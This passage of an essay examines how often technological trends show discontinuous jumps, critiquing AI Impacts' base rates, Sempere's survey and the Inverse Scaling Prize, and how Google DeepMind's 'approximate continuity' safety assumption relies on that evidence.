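The 32% covers however many years of data AI Impacts had for each trend, which was 34 for chess programs and thousands for tall structures. A trend has more chances to jump in a longer period, so the figure is hard to apply to AI without deciding how many years to count.

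The yearly rate depends on the method of averaging. Suppose one trend jumped once in 5,000 years and another once in 100. Their separate rates are 0.02% and 1%, which average 0.51%, but together they had two jumps in 5,100 years, or about 0.04% a year. AI Impacts got its 0.1% by averaging separate rates. When it pooled the years of all its metrics, it got about 0.02% a year, though thousands of early years with poor data heavily influence that figure.

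The 14% figure is the most relevant to what people usually want to know about AI, which is whether it will reach a particular level of ability in a jump. Jumps take up few years but include a lot of progress. For example, no bridge had spanned even 600 metres before the George Washington Bridge, so the record passed 800 metres during that bridge's jump. If human-level AI is like a randomly chosen point on one of these trends, it has about a 14% chance of falling inside a large, robust jump. By contrast, a rate of 0.1% a year gives only about a 1% chance of a jump in any given decade.

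### Why the rates are probably too high

AI Impacts chose trends partly because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and said its cases were probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. It therefore treated the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. It said it was more interested in how easy large discontinuities were to find and when they arose than in how common they were.

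An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 trends and 50 of them contain a jump. People nominate 40% of the trends with a jump and 4% of the rest, because jumps are memorable. That makes 20 nominees with a jump and 38 without. A researcher who checks all 58 without error will find jumps in 34% of them, although the rate among all 1,000 trends is 5%.

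The same calculation works for any numbers if one uses odds:

odds among nominees = true odds × (share of jumping trends nominated ÷ share of smooth trends nominated)

In the example, the true odds that a trend jumped are 1 to 19, and people are ten times as likely to nominate a trend that jumped, so the odds among nominees are 10 to 19. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. If its list reflects the same tenfold preference, the true share is about 4%. With a threefold preference, it is about 13%. Nobody has measured the real preference, so we can't tell from the data how far below 32% the true share is.

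The true share could be above 32%. AI Impacts favoured trends with data that were easy to collect, and these may be smoother than trends nobody recorded carefully. It studied some trends for only short periods, so it may have missed jumps outside them. Its robustness test rejects real jumps when the earlier records are poor. The sample is also small. Even if the trends had been independent random draws, 12 out of 38 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 47%. So 32% is uncertain as an upper bound, even setting aside whether AI resembles the technologies on the list.

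### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

In 2020 Sempere tried to avoid the selection effect by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which had not been compiled with discontinuities in mind. Sempere judged whether each technology had shown a discontinuity, mostly by reading its Wikipedia entry. Nineteen seemed to have had one, thirteen might have, and eighteen probably had not.

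Sempere called twelve of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the fifty technologies, and assumed that a more thorough investigation would confirm a third of those twelve as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, leaving four out of fifty, or 8%. If 8% is right and the two projects measured the same thing, trends with a jump were about five times as likely as smooth ones to end up on AI Impacts' list.

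The survey has its own biases. Wikipedia's editors presumably favour famous inventions, and Sempere suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would see too many of them. But he also thought that AI Impacts' robustness test excluded real jumps for lack of good data, which would make 8% too low.

A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the 32% and the 24% describe different stages of the same process. AI Impacts had started with technologies that people brought to its attention, dropped some after a quick look, and then collected data on the strong candidates. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that had a large, robust jump. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates.

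AI Impacts had already investigated eight of Sempere's fifty technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big discontinuities and the eighth as a medium "maybe". AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Excluding the "maybe", the rate is three out of seven, or 43%. If the same share of Sempere's twelve big discontinuities were confirmed, there would be about five in fifty, close to the four Sempere guessed. But eight cases is a very small sample, and Sempere pointed out that a true rate of 32% would produce two successes out of eight about as often as three.

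The researcher also doubted that the categories were comparable, since they ranged in breadth from robotics to condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, so it may well include a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrower ones, although medium discontinuities were more common in the broad categories. AI is arguably a broad category too, but many jumps within it might not matter much. The researcher thought a jump in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

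Sempere's yearly rates vary even more. Among technologies with a big discontinuity, it came an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned, which is roughly 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing and counting from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later, lowers the average to 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. Both figures include only technologies that had a big discontinuity.

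For AI, Sempere suggested a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity and, if there is one, perhaps a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. He said this adjustment was not principled. One critic thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance of one around human-level AI much lower. The critic's reason was that the jump would have to happen at a particular point in the field's progress, after decades of work had probably used up many of the easy gains.

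### Academic evidence

Innovation researchers have also looked for discontinuities, which some have defined as dramatic gains in price or performance. Park and Magee (2016) reviewed this work in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* and concluded that no known results showed "statistically reliable discontinuities in performance". Earlier studies had given examples from industries such as cement, glass and airlines, but Park and Magee argued that in a fast-improving field, a few missing records can make steady progress look like a leap. They cited evidence that performance improves exponentially over the long term in every technological domain.

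Park and Magee therefore used citations between patents to look for discontinuities in knowledge instead. Their best measure scores patents higher if they join separate lines of work and strongly influence later patents. It identified patents behind a well-known advance in magnetic data storage. A patent can be a breakthrough in this sense without any sudden gain in performance.

Their review is a good reason to distrust lists of famous breakthroughs, but it doesn't show that performance never jumps. Missing records could plausibly explain the strange cotton gins of the eighteenth century, but not nuclear weapons, because nobody had built an explosive with power between that of chemical explosives and the first atomic bombs. Long-run exponential growth is also compatible with occasional jumps. However, AI Impacts' later work would only partly answer Park and Magee, because a researcher judged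 robustness without a statistical test.

### The bounty as a research method

How the examples were selected matters much less if the aim is to learn how jumps happen. One well-documented case, whoever suggested it, is enough to show that a mechanism exists. For example, the first non-stop Atlantic flight shows how a jump can come from crossing a threshold.

The bounty's incentives were poorly suited to measuring how often discontinuities occur. Paying more for interesting examples encourages people to submit striking stories. AI Impacts also had to do most of the checking itself, which probably contributed to the backlog.

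A shortage of good entries can also lead to the wrong conclusion, as Grace admitted it had for her. She initially thought that jumps were rare because few suggestions were promising and the suggested discontinuities often turned out not to be discontinuous. Later the group received better suggestions and found many jumps where it had not been looking for them. Grace decided that its deliberate searches had not been very effective. By 2020 she thought that large discontinuities were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". Her view changed partly because more systematic methods turned up jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph.

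So the share of nominees with a jump probably overstates how common jumps are, while the number of good nominations may understate it. A member of the team later wrote that it would be great to have a random sample instead of a brainstormed one, and Grace listed this among the open questions. Random sampling would be hard because many of the trends chosen would have no usable data. A bounty might work better if it paid for measurements of trends that the researchers had drawn at random, and paid the same for a smooth trend as for a jump.

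The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, had stricter rules. Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger, and the organisers wanted examples of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), they offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants had to submit a dataset, explain why the task mattered, and plot the results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Entrants in the first round could get feedback and results from other models, then improve their entries for the second.

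This moved much of the checking to the entrants. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* reports more than 80 unique submissions in four months. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes and found no submission important and robust enough for the grand prize.

Even these examples did not all last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven winning tasks, performance fell as models grew but recovered in sufficiently large ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all of the inverse-scaling tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a winning task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking when its outcome was misleading. Even if the original measurements were all correct, they could be a poor guide to how the next model would perform.

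The prize couldn't show how common inverse scaling was either, for the same reason as AI Impacts' bounty. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a rate because it counts cases in samples from existing benchmarks. It found inverse scaling on 115 of 1,485 problems, or about 8%, with rates from 3.9% to 11.3% depending on the benchmark. These are individual problems, not whole tasks, so the rate can't be compared directly with the prize's results. The winning examples were still useful as leads. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), for instance, extends the idea to tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

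### Google DeepMind's use of the findings

Google DeepMind has since used AI Impacts' work to help justify its safety strategy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. One of the paper's assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If so, researchers can test safety methods on each generation of systems and correct mistakes before the next. Shah and colleagues accept that some sudden improvements will happen, but assume that they will not be too large, too frequent or too general.

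Part of their argument is that when thousands of researchers work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one then has a limited effect on the whole, either because the unsolved problems hold progress back or because the gain is only one of many. Shah and colleagues looked to AI Impacts for historical evidence and described its investigation as a search for rapid progress on "metrics that people were optimizing for".

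Many of the metrics don't fit that description. AI Impacts excluded things almost nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, but it did not require that people had been trying hard to improve a metric. Sixteen of the 38 metrics were product features, which are useful but not an object's main purpose. AI Impacts found 32 of its 39 large discontinuities in these sixteen.

Correcting the description may help DeepMind's argument. The six trends closest to a product's main purpose had no large discontinuities. If each had been as likely to have one as the average trend in the investigation, the chance of finding none would have been only about one in twenty. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace left open whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into improving them. Nuclear weapons fit that idea poorly, since the Manhattan Project spent around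 $23 billion in 2018 dollars and still produced an enormous jump.

The citation for a low base rate is a bigger problem. Shah and colleagues present the low rate as a conclusion from an extensive search, but they cite *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page AI Impacts first published in February 2018. There, AI Impacts said that discontinuities of more than about ten years were rare, that it had verified "around five examples", and that it had not finished investigating. It last updated the page in May 2020, a month after reporting 88 such discontinuities, but the page still gives the old count. Shah and colleagues may be right that the rate is low, since the later sample was so skewed, but the full investigation did not establish it.

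AI Impacts' replies to people who think AI is special also rely on the low base rate. One argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it would make a huge leap. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are still rare. It gave a similar reply to the argument that a system able to replace a person at every part of a job would already be far better than people at some parts. Both replies are weaker if discontinuities are more common than AI Impacts thought in 2018.

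Another reply depends less on the base rate. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump while value for money barely changed. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because their power jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not clearly do so.

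AI Impacts measured progress against time, while DeepMind's assumption concerns progress against inputs. A sudden increase in spending could therefore cause a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition without contradicting DeepMind's assumption. So the historical rates would be a poor match for the assumption even if the sample were random.

### Evidence from AI itself

Shah and colleagues cite more direct evidence from language models, including research in which scores on broad benchmarks were predictable to within 20 percentage points when training computing power increased tenfold. Another study predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power.

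Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. One was GPT-4, trained with roughly ten times the computation of its predecessor, on a task called Hindsight Neglect. That task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which had paid people to find tasks with unusual trends, so the case is weak evidence of how often performance jumps on ordinary tasks.

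Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each part of a ten-part answer right 80% of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time. If its accuracy on each part rises to 95%, its accuracy on whole answers rises to about 60%. Scoring each part separately would make the progress look much smoother. But as Shah and colleagues point out, people often care about the whole answer, and they may think of the smoother measure only after seeing the jump.

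They also mention a risk that benchmark trends could miss. Someone outside a company might discover a better way to use a model that is already public, and many users would then gain new abilities before anyone had tested those abilities for safety.

AI progress could also speed up without a jump in level. For example, a company's models might start to improve twice as fast after AI systems take over part of its research.

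AI Impacts' method would probably not count this as a discontinuity. If a new model comes out every three months, each one is about three months further ahead of the old trend than the last. After ten years, AI would be a decade ahead of the old trend, though no single model would have made a jump. DeepMind's assumption also allows for this, because automated research is an increase in inputs. Shah and colleagues concluded that safety work would also need help from AI to keep up.
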